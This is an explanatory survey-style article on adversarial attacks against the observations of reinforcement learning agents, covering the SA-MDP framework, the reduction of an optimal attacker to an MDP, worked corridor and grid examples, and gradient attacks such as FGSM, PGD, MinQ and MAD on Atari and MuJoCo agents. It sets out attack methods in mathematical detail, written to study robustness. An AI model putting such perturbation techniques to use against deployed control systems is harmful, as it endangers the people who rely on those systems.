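# Reinforcement-learned attacks on the observations of reinforcement learning agents

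## Background: agents, observations and the attacker's powers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games and control simulated robots. Since 2017 they have known that a well-trained agent can fail badly when someone makes small changes to its observations, sometimes too small for a person to notice.

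An attacker can use reinforcement learning to search for the most damaging sequence of changes to an agent's observations, by training a second agent whose reward is whatever the first one loses. The trained agent under attack is the victim, the function that alters its observations is the adversary, and whoever runs that function is the attacker.

### The decision process

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

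For a car that drives itself home, the state is its position on the map, the actions are the turns available at each junction, and the transition rule determines where each turn leads. If the car receives a reward of −1 for every minute on the road, it maximizes its total reward by taking the fastest route.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V^π(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q function Q^π(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows π.

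Suppose that at junction A a left turn gets the car home in two minutes and a right turn in six, and set γ = 1 for simplicity. Then Q(A, left) = −2 and Q(A, right) = −6, and a policy that turns left at A has V(A) = −2. The difference of 4 is the damage an attacker does by causing one wrong turn at A.

Deep reinforcement learning represents these functions with neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q value of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. For continuous actions such as motor torques, the network of an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution. The agent samples its action from that distribution or, in many tests, uses the mean. An attacker's perturbation affects a DQN agent's behaviour at a given step only if it changes the top-ranked action, while a PPO agent's torques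 change continuously with the perturbation.

### What the attacker changes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the attack with a car that plans its route from GPS readings and hits a wall when a reading is wrong. The wrong reading changes the policy's input but not the car's position. In the example above, suppose the car is at A but the GPS places it at the next junction, B, where the policy turns right. The car turns right at A and continues from the street to the right of A, four minutes worse off. The false reading affects the journey only through the action the policy chooses.

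One time step under attack runs as follows:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary ν takes s as input and outputs a perturbed observation ŝ = ν(s), which must lie in the perturbation set B(s).
3. The victim draws an action a from π(·|ŝ).
4. The environment computes the reward from s and a, and moves to the next state according to p(·|s, a).

Step 4 does not use the false observation ŝ. The adversary only changes the victim's action distribution from π(a|s) to π(a|ν(s)). If the victim would act the same way on every observation in B(s), the adversary has no effect in state s. This arrangement is the 2020 paper's state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

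In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish four points in a time step where an attacker can interfere. A state attack changes the environment itself, so the observation, reward and next state all follow from the altered state. An observation attack changes only what the victim observes. An action attack replaces the victim's chosen action before it reaches the environment. A reward attack falsifies the reward signal and has no effect on the behaviour of a victim whose policy is fixed.

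Attacks also differ in timing. Poisoning attacks tamper with training data, which corrupts the policy while the agent is still learning. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists such training-phase attacks separately from inference-phase attacks, which target a trained model. The observation attack in the GPS example is an inference-phase attack, since the victim's network stays frozen throughout.

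Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that some authors use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean robustness to a changed environment, such as a robot whose mass or joint friction differs from its value in training. Such an agent still observes the true state. Other work trains an opponent that acts in the same world as the victim and changes the true state through its own moves, which an observation adversary cannot do.

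### Budget, access and the measure of success

With no limit on B(s) the problem would be trivial, since the adversary could feed the victim a blank screen. The usual limit is an ℓ∞ bound:

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i}

At each time step, the adversary may change all the pixels or sensor values at once, each by up to ε, which is called the budget. Any unused budget does not carry over to later steps.

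The meaning of a given ε depends on the scale of the observation. Atari experiments scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so one grey level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, found that ε = 0.001 was in many cases enough to cut an agent's return by half or more. Rounding to 8 bits would erase a change that small, so an attacker has to write directly to the network's input, after the image processing, rather than alter the picture on the screen. This limits who could carry out the attack, and the same limit applies to many of the striking Atari results. On robot tasks, the bound applies to normalised observations, so that a height in metres and an angular velocity in radians per second are on a common scale.

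Huang and colleagues also tried an ℓ1 bound, which caps the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. In one frame of Pong, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the victim's network and compute how any change to the input would alter its output, while a black-box attacker can only run the victim and record what happens. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, assume a white-box attacker who has no model of the environment but can learn from observed states, actions and rewards.

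Papers differ in how they use "white-box" and "black-box". Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows the policy, the transition rule and the rewards, which is enough to compute the best attack without any learning. The black-box attacker in Huang and colleagues' experiments has no access to the victim's network and crafts perturbations against a substitute agent trained on the same game. Even the weaker attackers can replace the victim's input at every step, and in most of this work they also observe the true state.

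An attack's success is measured by the attacked return, the total reward the victim earns in an episode while under attack. A lower attacked return means a stronger attack. Agents usually train on discounted rewards, but experimenters report the undiscounted sum, averaged over episodes. Huang and colleagues averaged over ten episodes, Zhang and colleagues used 50 in their 2021 paper, and Sun and colleagues used 1,000 in their Atari tests.

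### The two test beds

Most of the evidence comes from two families of simulated tasks. The first uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to model walking and hopping bodies.

The smallest task is Hopper, a one-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the agent observes 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles, and six velocities. It controls the torques at three joints. Each step earns a fixed reward for staying upright plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends when the figure falls or after 1,000 steps, so a very low return usually means an early fall. Moving backwards makes the forward reward negative, so an attack can push the return below zero.

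Ant, a four-legged body, is the largest of the four tasks in common use. It has 111 observed numbers, 84 of which are contact forces on the parts of the body, according to the older Gym documentation. The version on Farama Foundation's *Ant* page has 105 observed numbers, so results on newer releases are not strictly comparable with those on older ones.

The table gives the returns that Sun and colleagues reported for their PPO victims without any attack, together with the budgets they used.

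| Task | Body | Observed numbers | Torques | Return without attack | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg | 11 | 3 | 3,167 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | two legs | 17 | 6 | 4,472 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | two-legged runner | 17 | 6 | 7,117 | 0.15 |
| Ant | four legs | 111 | 8 | 5,687 | 0.15 |

For comparison, EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page lists reward thresholds of 4,800 for HalfCheetah and 6,000 for Ant, which are the benchmark's marks of good performance. These victims are competent, so a collapse under attack does not mean that they had learned the task poorly.

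The second family consists of games for the Atari 2600 console. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, set the pattern for the input. It reduced each frame from 210×160 pixels to 84×84 and stacked the last four frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the frames are stacked because a single frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity. Each observation therefore contains 28,224 numbers, while the agent has at most 18 possible actions. An attacker who wants to learn a perturbation directly has to choose a value for each of the 28,224 numbers at every step.

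Scores differ so much between games that a victim's return under attack is hard to interpret without its ordinary score. The scores below come from Sun and colleagues, except those for Bank Heist, which come from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a method for training a network that outputs a probability for each action.

| Game | Aim | DQN victim | A2C victim |
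|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | win rallies; the score runs from −21 to +21 | 21 | 20 |
| Boxing | land more punches than the opponent | 96 | – |
| Freeway | cross a busy road as often as possible | 34 | – |
| Road Runner | collect seed and escape a pursuer | 46,278 | 34,367 |
| Seaquest | shoot enemies and rescue divers | 10,650 | 1,752 |
| Alien | clear a maze while avoiding aliens | 1,623 | 1,615 |
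| Tutankham | collect treasure in a tomb | 227 | 258 |
| Breakout | knock out bricks with a ball | – | 356 |
| Bank Heist | rob banks and evade the police | 1,308 | – |

The comparison has to stay within one agent, as the two Seaquest victims show. The A2C victim scores 1,752 undisturbed, but an attack that cut the DQN victim to that score would have removed most of its points. Many of the games also have a minimum score. A Pong victim at −21 has lost every point, so a stronger adversary could be distinguished there only if it reached the same score with a smaller budget.

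### From gradient attacks to learned adversaries

The first attacks on trained agents adapted methods from image classification, where researchers already used a network's gradients to find small, harmful changes to an input. Huang and colleagues applied one such method to Atari agents in February 2017. A few months later, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) used the agent's value function to decide when to inject a perturbation, and found this more efficient than attacking every frame. Neither attack was trained on the reward the victim would lose over a whole episode. In 2019 Russo and Proutiere formulated the attacker's problem as an MDP and trained attacks on it by reinforcement learning. The SA-MDP followed in 2020 and gave the field a common framework for attack and defence. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained neural-network adversaries against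 MuJoCo agents, and Sun and colleagues proposed a method that also works on images.

Research shifted towards learned attacks because an attack gives only an upper bound on the victim's worst-case return. If an adversary lowers a victim's return from 3,000 to 1,400, the worst case is 1,400 or lower, but that result alone doesn't show how much lower. A victim that withstands a weak adversary may not be robust at all. The designer of a safety-critical system needs to know how low an adversary with a given budget can drive a fixed victim's return.

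## The attacker's problem as a Markov decision process

An attacker can find the lowest return it can force on a fixed victim by solving an ordinary MDP in which the attacker takes the agent's place. If the environment has few states, the attacker can compute an exact solution. If it has many, the attacker can use the same learning algorithms that trained the victim.

### The state-adversarial decision process

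In 2020 Zhang and colleagues defined the SA-MDP as a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). Every element except B belongs to any MDP, including the set of states S and the set of actions A. B gives the perturbation set B(s) for each state s. A false observation is always a state of the same environment, so B(s) is a subset of S. The reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state s and the action a.

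Suppose that the victim π and the adversary ν are both fixed. The victim's action in state s then follows π(a|ν(s)), which depends only on s, so the two together amount to a single policy that acts on true states. Write V_ν(s) for the victim's expected discounted return from s under this adversary. It satisfies the usual recursive equation for the value of a policy:

V_ν(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V_ν(s′)]

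The false observation ν(s) appears only in the weights on the actions. The attacker seeks the ν that minimizes V_ν.

An SA-MDP resembles a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives a noisy observation of the true state. The noise in a POMDP has fixed probabilities that do not depend on the agent's policy, whereas the adversary in an SA-MDP chooses the error that most harms the particular agent it is attacking.

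### Folding the victim into the environment

Because the victim's policy is fixed, its probability of each action given a false observation ŝ never changes. The attacker can therefore treat the victim's choice as another random event in the environment.

Zhang and colleagues proved a lemma to this effect in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues built their learned attack on it in 2021. For any SA-MDP and any fixed, stationary victim π (one whose policy does not change over time), there is an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is the optimal adversary against π. Its states are the true states, and its actions are the observations that the adversary can show. Its transition rule averages the environment's transitions over the victim's response:

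p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

Its reward is the victim's reward with the sign changed:

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − [Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a) R(s, a, s′)] / [Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)] if ŝ is in B(s)

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = C if ŝ is not in B(s)

The fraction is the victim's average reward once s′ is known. An average is needed because several actions may lead to the same next state, and each may earn a different reward. Suppose the victim, shown ŝ, picks each of two actions half the time. The first leads to s′ with probability 0.9 and earns 1, while the second leads there with probability 0.1 and earns nothing. If the environment moves to s′, the victim took the first action with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so its expected reward is 0.9 and the attacker's is −0.9.

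The denominator equals p̂(s′|s, ŝ), so it cancels when the attacker averages over next states. When the reward depends only on the state and action, the formula reduces to R̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a|ŝ) R(s, a), which is the version in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024).

The constant C is a penalty for showing an observation outside B(s). It has to be so bad that no later gain could make up for it. Let m be the smallest reward the victim can receive in one step and M the largest. An attacker who always stays within B(s) receives at least −M per step, or −M/(1 − γ) in total. An attacker who breaks the limit once receives C at that step and at most −m at each later one, which comes to at most C − γm/(1 − γ). Breaking the limit is therefore always the worse choice if

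C < γm/(1 − γ) − M/(1 − γ)

The proof also requires C < −M, so that a forbidden step gives the attacker less reward than any permitted one. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must be below −19. With γ = 0.99, it must be below −199, because the attacker has more future reward to gain from a violation.

The proof uses the penalty so that every state can have the same set of actions. An attacker can get the same result without the penalty by considering only observations in B(s), and the neural-network adversaries of 2021 clip their output to the permitted range.

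### What follows for the attacker

Because the attacker's problem reduces to an MDP, the standard results about MDPs apply to it. An MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1 has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. This same policy is optimal for every distribution of starting states, which Grand-Clément (2026) calls "uniformly optimal" in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

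An optimal adversary therefore exists, and it can be a lookup table with one false observation for each true state. Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2020 that the adversary was deterministic and depended only on the current state, and they left other kinds of adversary to future work. Against a fixed, memoryless victim, this assumption does not weaken the attacker, because an MDP's best deterministic stationary policy does as well as any policy that randomises or uses the full history.

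Uniform optimality means that a single adversary is the most damaging from every state. If one adversary were more damaging from state x and another from state y, the attacker could combine them by using in each state whichever false observation leads to the lower value for the victim. The combination would be at least as damaging as either one from both states, because the victim's response to an observation doesn't depend on how it reached the current state. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues showed that sometimes no single victim policy is best from every state when each policy faces its own worst adversary.

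### The Bellman equation for the optimal adversary

Let V* be the victim's value under the optimal adversary. It satisfies the equation V* = LV*, where L is an operator that takes any estimate V of the values and returns a new one:

(LV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

For each state, the operator computes the victim's average reward plus the discounted value of the next state under every permitted false observation, and keeps the lowest result. The victim's action probabilities for each observation are fixed. An agent looking for its own best policy would use a similar operator, but with a maximum over actions instead of a minimum over observations.

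Applying L repeatedly leads to V* because L is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together. Suppose the estimates V₁ and V₂ differ by at most d in every state. For any given ŝ, the two sums contain the same rewards and probabilities, so they differ by at most γd. Taking the minimum can't widen this gap. If ŝ₂ is the best choice under V₂, the minimum under V₁ is no higher than the value of ŝ₂ under V₁, which exceeds its value under V₂ by at most γd. The same argument works with V₁ and V₂ exchanged, so LV₁ and LV₂ differ by at most γd in every state.

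By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting estimate. Each pass over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes at most 44 passes with γ = 0.9 and at most 459 with γ = 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for small problems starts by setting every state's value to zero. It then sweeps through the states repeatedly, replacing each value with the minimum above, until the largest change in a sweep falls below a chosen threshold. It needs the environment's transition probabilities and a list of the observations in each B(s), so it is practical only when both are small enough to write out.

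### A corridor with two traps

As an example, a corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. Cells 0 and 6 are traps with a reward of −1, and cell 3 is the goal with a reward of +1. The episode ends at any of the three. The victim always steps towards cell 3 from the cell it is shown, so it steps right if it sees 1 or 2 and left if it sees 4 or 5. The victim starts in cell 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The attacker may show the victim any non-terminal cell at most k cells from its true position.

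Without an attack, the victim reaches the goal from cell 2 in one step, so cell 2 is worth 1. Cell 1 is one step further away, so it is worth 0.9. The right half of the corridor mirrors the left.

In cell 2 with k = 1, the attacker can show the victim only cells 1 and 2. The victim steps right on seeing either, so the attack has no effect.

With k = 2, the attacker can also show cell 4 when the victim is in cell 2. The victim then steps left into cell 1. When the victim is in cell 1, the attacker can show only cell 1 or 2, so the victim steps right, back into cell 2. The victim moves between these two cells forever and earns nothing.

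With k = 3, the attacker can show the victim cell 4 even when the victim is in cell 1. The victim steps left twice into the trap. Its return is −1 discounted by one step, or −0.9.

| Distance k | Shown in cell 2 | Shown in cell 1 | Value of cell 2 | Value of cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 4 | −0.9 | −1 |

For k = 2, the Bellman equation for cell 2 is V(2) = min(1, 0.9 V(1)). The value is 1 if the attacker lets the victim reach the goal and 0.9 V(1) if it sends the victim left. In cell 1 the attacker has no real choice, so V(1) = 0.9 V(2). The table starts from the values without an attack, and each sweep updates cell 2 first.

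| Sweep | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.109 |

Each intermediate value corresponds to an attacker who diverts the victim a limited number of times and then stops. One diversion delays the reward by two steps, which makes cell 2 worth 0.9² = 0.81, and two diversions make it worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Each further sweep allows one more diversion, and the value tends to zero because the optimal attacker never stops. The values shrink by a factor of 0.81 per sweep, faster than the guaranteed 0.9, because cell 1 already uses the new value of cell 2. Starting from zero would give the right answer immediately.

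The corridor also illustrates uniform optimality. With k = 3, the attacker has three permitted observations in each of cells 1 and 5 and four in each of cells 2 and 4, so there are 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 144 deterministic adversaries. Four of them are optimal from every cell, and they differ only in choices that do not affect the victim's step.

A larger k can never help the victim, since the attacker keeps all its earlier options. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* to find how much observation error a policy can tolerate before its value falls below a threshold. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible error sizes and computes the worst case at the midpoint. In the corridor, the largest tolerable k is 1 for any threshold above 0 and up to 1, because the victim's value drops from 1 to 0 when k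 rises to 2. A test with k = 1 would therefore not reveal what a slightly stronger attacker could do.

### Weakness in the policy itself

The victim in the corridor has no neural network, and its policy is optimal when the sensor is accurate. It still fails because cells 2 and 4 are close together and require opposite actions.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues showed the same failure on a two-dimensional grid. The agent earned +1 at a target, where the game ended, and −1 whenever it met a trap. They computed its policy exactly by policy iteration and stored it in a table, so there was no approximation error for an attacker to exploit. Without an attack, the agent reached the target. They allowed an adversary to report a neighbouring cell (up, down, left or right) instead of the true one, and solved the attacker's MDP. The resulting adversary kept leading the agent into a trap indefinitely.

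The paper gives the agent's reward under attack as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted sum, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, even a penalty of −1 at every step would total only −10.

Zhang and colleagues use the grid to distinguish two kinds of weakness. The first is in the function approximator. A neural network may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered image, for example by misplacing the ball in Pong. The second, which they call the intrinsic weakness of the policy, remains even when the agent reads its observation perfectly. A smoother network could fix the first without affecting the second. A policy with memory, computed for the same grid and adversary, earned close to the full reward, so the weakness on the grid was avoidable.

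A three-state example from the 2020 paper shows that a policy can score well ordinarily and still do very badly in the worst case. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The optimal policy always picks the rewarded action and has a value of 100. The rewarded action is the same in the second and third states but different in the first. The adversary can show the agent any state, so it shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the others. The agent then always picks the wrong action, and the value falls to 0. A policy that flips a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the attack, because its behaviour does not depend on what it observes.

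These examples show that the intrinsic weakness exists, but not how much it contributes to the failures of deep agents. An error of one cell is large on a small grid, whereas the budgets in Atari experiments are often too small to change what a person would see on the screen. Zhang and colleagues consider the function approximator the more likely source of weakness in Atari agents. The attacker's MDP covers both sources of weakness because its transition rule uses the victim's actual response to each observation, whatever the cause.

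### Attacks on states, actions and rewards

McMahan and colleagues extended the reduction to all four points at which an attacker can interfere. They call the result a meta-MDP. It splits each time step into four smaller steps, and the attacker has one decision to make in each:

1. The attacker sees the state s and may replace it.
2. The attacker sees the observation o and may replace it. The victim then chooses an action.
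3. The attacker sees the action a and may replace it. The environment then generates a reward.
4. The attacker sees the reward r and may replace it. The environment then moves to its next state.

A state of the meta-MDP records what has happened so far within the current time step: first s, then (s, o), then (s, o, a), then (s, o, a, r). The attacker can discard this record when the next time step begins, so it needs only a small, constant amount of memory. Since four steps of the meta-MDP make up one time step, the discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), which is about 0.974 for γ = 0.9.

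The attacker receives a reward g(s, a, r) at the fourth small step. Setting g = −r gives the usual aim of minimising the victim's return. The attacker could instead receive 1 whenever the victim takes the action that some target policy would take, which turns the attack into an attempt to control the victim. If the attacker can interfere at only one point, as in the observation attack of the SA-MDP, the only permitted choice at the other three is to leave the value unchanged.

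McMahan and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the meta-MDP is an optimal attack. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute such an attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment, and one who knows neither can learn it by running the victim and recording a polynomial number of interactions. Both results require that the rewards take finitely many values or that the attacker does not change them, since otherwise there would be infinitely many possible records (s, o, a, r).

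The test environment for the method is a 10 × 10 grid with lava cells. The victim has 20 steps to reach the opposite corner. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Without interference, its optimal policy scores 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions of the grid, which the victim's normal path crosses.

| Attack | Victim's score |
|---|---|
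| None | 3 |
| On the state | 0 |
| On the observation | −100 |
| On the action | −160 |

The scores correspond to five entries into lava under the observation attack and eight under the action attack. The action attack is at least as strong here because it can force any move directly, whereas an observation attacker has to find a false position from which the victim's own policy would walk into the lava. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) treats action attacks separately, as attacks on the link between the agent's decision and its execution. The state attack did the least damage, although it might seem the most powerful. The attacker could put the victim on a lava cell, but the victim walked straight off it.

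The word "polynomial" refers to the number of states, which limits what the result means for deep reinforcement learning. An Atari observation consists of 28,224 pixel values with 256 levels each, so the number of conceivable observations has about 68,000 digits, far too many for any algorithm to visit one by one. MuJoCo observations are continuous, so there are infinitely many.

One result from McMahan and colleagues does not depend on the number of states. In a linear MDP, each transition probability is the inner product of a feature vector for the state and action and another vector for the next state. The computation needed to solve it depends on the number of features. If the environment and the victim's policy are both linear, so is the meta-MDP, and it needs at most one more feature than whichever of the two has more. The proof relies on the meta-MDP's small steps because each involves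 either the victim's probabilities or the environment's, but not both. The single-step transition rule p̂ multiplies the two sets of probabilities, and the product of two linear functions is quadratic.

A victim with a deep network is generally not linear in this sense. The reduction still gives the attacker the right problem to solve against such a victim, but a learning algorithm is not guaranteed to find the optimal solution.

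### What the reduction requires

The victim's policy π has to stay fixed because it is part of the transition rule p̂. If the victim kept learning during the attack, p̂ would change from step to step, and the attacker would have to include the victim's learning process in the state, including the current weights of its network. If the victim's designer chooses a policy in anticipation of the attack, the problem becomes a game between designer and attacker, which is much harder to solve.

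The attacker's options must also depend only on the current state. A budget that resets at every time step satisfies this condition. If the attacker could alter at most ten observations in an episode, the best choice in a given state would depend on how many alterations it had left. The reduction would then work only if the state included this number.

The same remedy applies to a victim with memory. Suppose the corridor victim moves one cell at a time and ignores any reading that implies a longer jump. A reading of 4 would then affect it after a reading of 5, but not after a reading of 1. The true cell alone no longer determines how the victim responds, so the attacker's state must also include the previous reading.

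In McMahan and colleagues' general construction, the attacker's state is a pair (m, s) of the victim's memory and the true state. The victim acts according to π(a|m, ŝ), and the false observation ŝ enters its memory, where it can influence the victim for several steps. The meta-MDP remains polynomial in the size of the victim's policy, but that size is the length of a full list of memories and responses, and the list grows quickly. A corridor victim that stores its last three readings, each of which can be any of four cells, has 64 possible memories.

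Whether a victim has memory in this sense can depend on where the attacker intervenes. An Atari agent receives its last four frames as one observation. If the attacker can rewrite all four frames at every step, no earlier perturbations remain and the victim is memoryless. If the attacker can alter only the newest frame, the three older frames still contain its earlier perturbations, so the attacker's state should include them.

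An attacker doesn't need to track the full history when the victim is a finite-state controller. Such a controller has a fixed number of internal nodes, each with its own action, and every observation moves it from one node to another. Kraske and colleagues studied an attacker that shifts the probabilities of the observations by a limited amount instead of replacing the observation outright. They proved that the worst attack needs to depend only on the current node, the environment's state and the victim's action, however long the episode has run. The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time, and they tested it on problems with tens of thousands of states.

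The attack becomes harder to compute if it cannot depend on the node. Kraske and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that measures the size and texture of sand grains to decide whether to cross. The rover can cross large, smooth grains and small, angular ones, but it gets stuck in the other two combinations. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so crossing is a mistake. If the rover has measured the size correctly, the attacker wants it to read "smooth". If it has already misread the grains as small, the attacker wants it to read "angular". An attacker whose errors may depend on the rover's memory can do both, but one that must use the same error probabilities in both cases has to compromise, which weakens the attack. This restriction also links decisions that the attacker could otherwise make separately, and the time bound for Kraske and colleagues' algorithm rises from polynomial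 to exponential.

When the victim uses a recurrent neural network, its memory is a vector of continuous numbers that an attacker may not be able to read. In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary its own recurrent network whenever the victim had one. Such an adversary can keep track of the observations it has already shown the victim, which largely determine the contents of the victim's memory.

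## Why attacks that plan one step at a time fall short

Learning an adversary by solving the attacker's MDP takes many episodes of training. An attack that needs less computation picks each perturbation separately, by optimising a quantity the attacker can compute from the current observation and the victim's networks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction, separating observation attacks that aim for a short-term change in the victim's decision from those that target the reward over the whole episode. The first group, called heuristic attacks, often does serious damage but can miss a worse outcome that takes several coordinated steps to reach.

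### What each attack optimises

Sun and colleagues divide the heuristic attacks into four types. In each state s, the attacker searches B(s) for the false observation ŝ that best meets its objective.

| Attack | Objective at each step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| MinBest | minimise π(a⁺\|ŝ), where a⁺ is the victim's preferred action in s | the policy network |
| MaxWorst | maximise π(a⁻\|ŝ), where a⁻ has the lowest Q value in s | the policy network and a Q function |
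| MinQ | minimise Σₐ π(a\|ŝ) Q^π(s, a) | the policy network and a Q function |
| MaxDiff | maximise the distance between π(·\|s) and π(·\|ŝ) | the policy network |

Huang and colleagues used the MinBest attack in 2017. In image classification, the attacker lowers the probability of the correct label. Atari frames have no labels, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim plays well and treated its top-ranked action as the correct one.

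Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected to the analogy between agents and classifiers. Any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, but some wrong actions harm an agent far more than others, and making the best action less likely need not make the worst one more likely. They therefore used the MaxWorst attack, which aims for the action with the lowest Q value. They call this attack "optimal" in a theorem, but only under their own definition of an attack, which concerns the probability of the worst action in the current state and does not cover the return over an episode.

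MinQ weights every action by its Q value. Against a victim that always takes its top-ranked action, MinQ matches MaxWorst if the budget is large enough to make the victim take the worst action. Otherwise, MinQ selects the worst action that the budget allows it to induce.

Continuous torques can't be listed and ranked, so the attacker follows the gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)) with respect to the false state ŝ. Q's first argument must remain the true state s because the torque acts on the real body. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that Pattanaik and colleagues' formula used the false state for both arguments, and found that the corrected version was more successful.

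Many victims have no Q function to exploit. PPO learns only the state value V(s), and minimising V(ŝ) is a poor substitute. A reading that shows a robot about to fall has a low value, but the victim's response to it may do little harm if the robot is actually upright. Against a PPO victim on Walker2d, this attack lowered the return only from 4,620 to 4,589.

Zhang and colleagues' solution was Robust Sarsa (RS), which is MinQ with a separately trained Q network. The attacker records the fixed victim's transitions (s, a, r, s′, a′) and trains the network to minimise the sum over them of

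[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first term fits Q to the rewards that the victim earns. The second, with weight λ, penalises sharp changes in Q between similar actions, because a spurious dip would point the attacker's gradient in a useless direction. RS lowered the same Walker2d victim's return to 914 and a Hopper victim's return from 3,168 to 779.

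The same paper introduced MaxDiff under the name maximal action difference (MAD) and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the distance. For a PPO agent whose action noise does not depend on the state, maximizing this divergence means moving the mean torques as far as possible, with each torque's change measured relative to its noise.

MAD is motivated by a theorem that bounds the victim's loss by a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities. The bound limits the harm from a small change, but a large change need not do much harm. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 19,802, although the values of two policies can differ by at most 200. On Walker2d, the victim still earned a reward of 4,469 under MAD.

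### Solving for the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as linear near the true observation. Let J be the quantity the attacker wants to increase and gᵢ its gradient with respect to coordinate i. A change of δᵢ in that coordinate then adds about gᵢδᵢ to J, so the best change within the budget is ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if it is negative:

ŝ = s + ε sign(∇J(s))

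The total increase is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. For an Atari observation of 28,224 numbers and ε = 0.001, this is about 28 times the average size of gᵢ, so changes too small to see can together change the agent's action.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each one, the attacker recomputes the gradient and clips every coordinate to within ε of its true value. Recomputing the gradient lets PGD follow curvature that FGSM does not account for. According to Schott and colleagues, PGD takes tens to hundreds of passes through the network, compared with a single forward and backward pass for FGSM.

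Two of the objectives need adjusting before an attacker can use their gradients. A DQN agent's choice of action does not change under most tiny perturbations, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q values into probabilities with a softmax when computing the attack, although the victim still took the top-ranked action. For MaxDiff, the distance is at its minimum of zero when ŝ = s, so the gradient vanishes where the search begins. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to each step to move away from this point.

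A better solver comes closer to the optimum of the objective but does not change the objective itself. In the 2020 tests, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 did not further lower the scores of the most robust Atari agents. Ten steps had apparently done most of the damage possible with this objective, but a different objective might still have done more.

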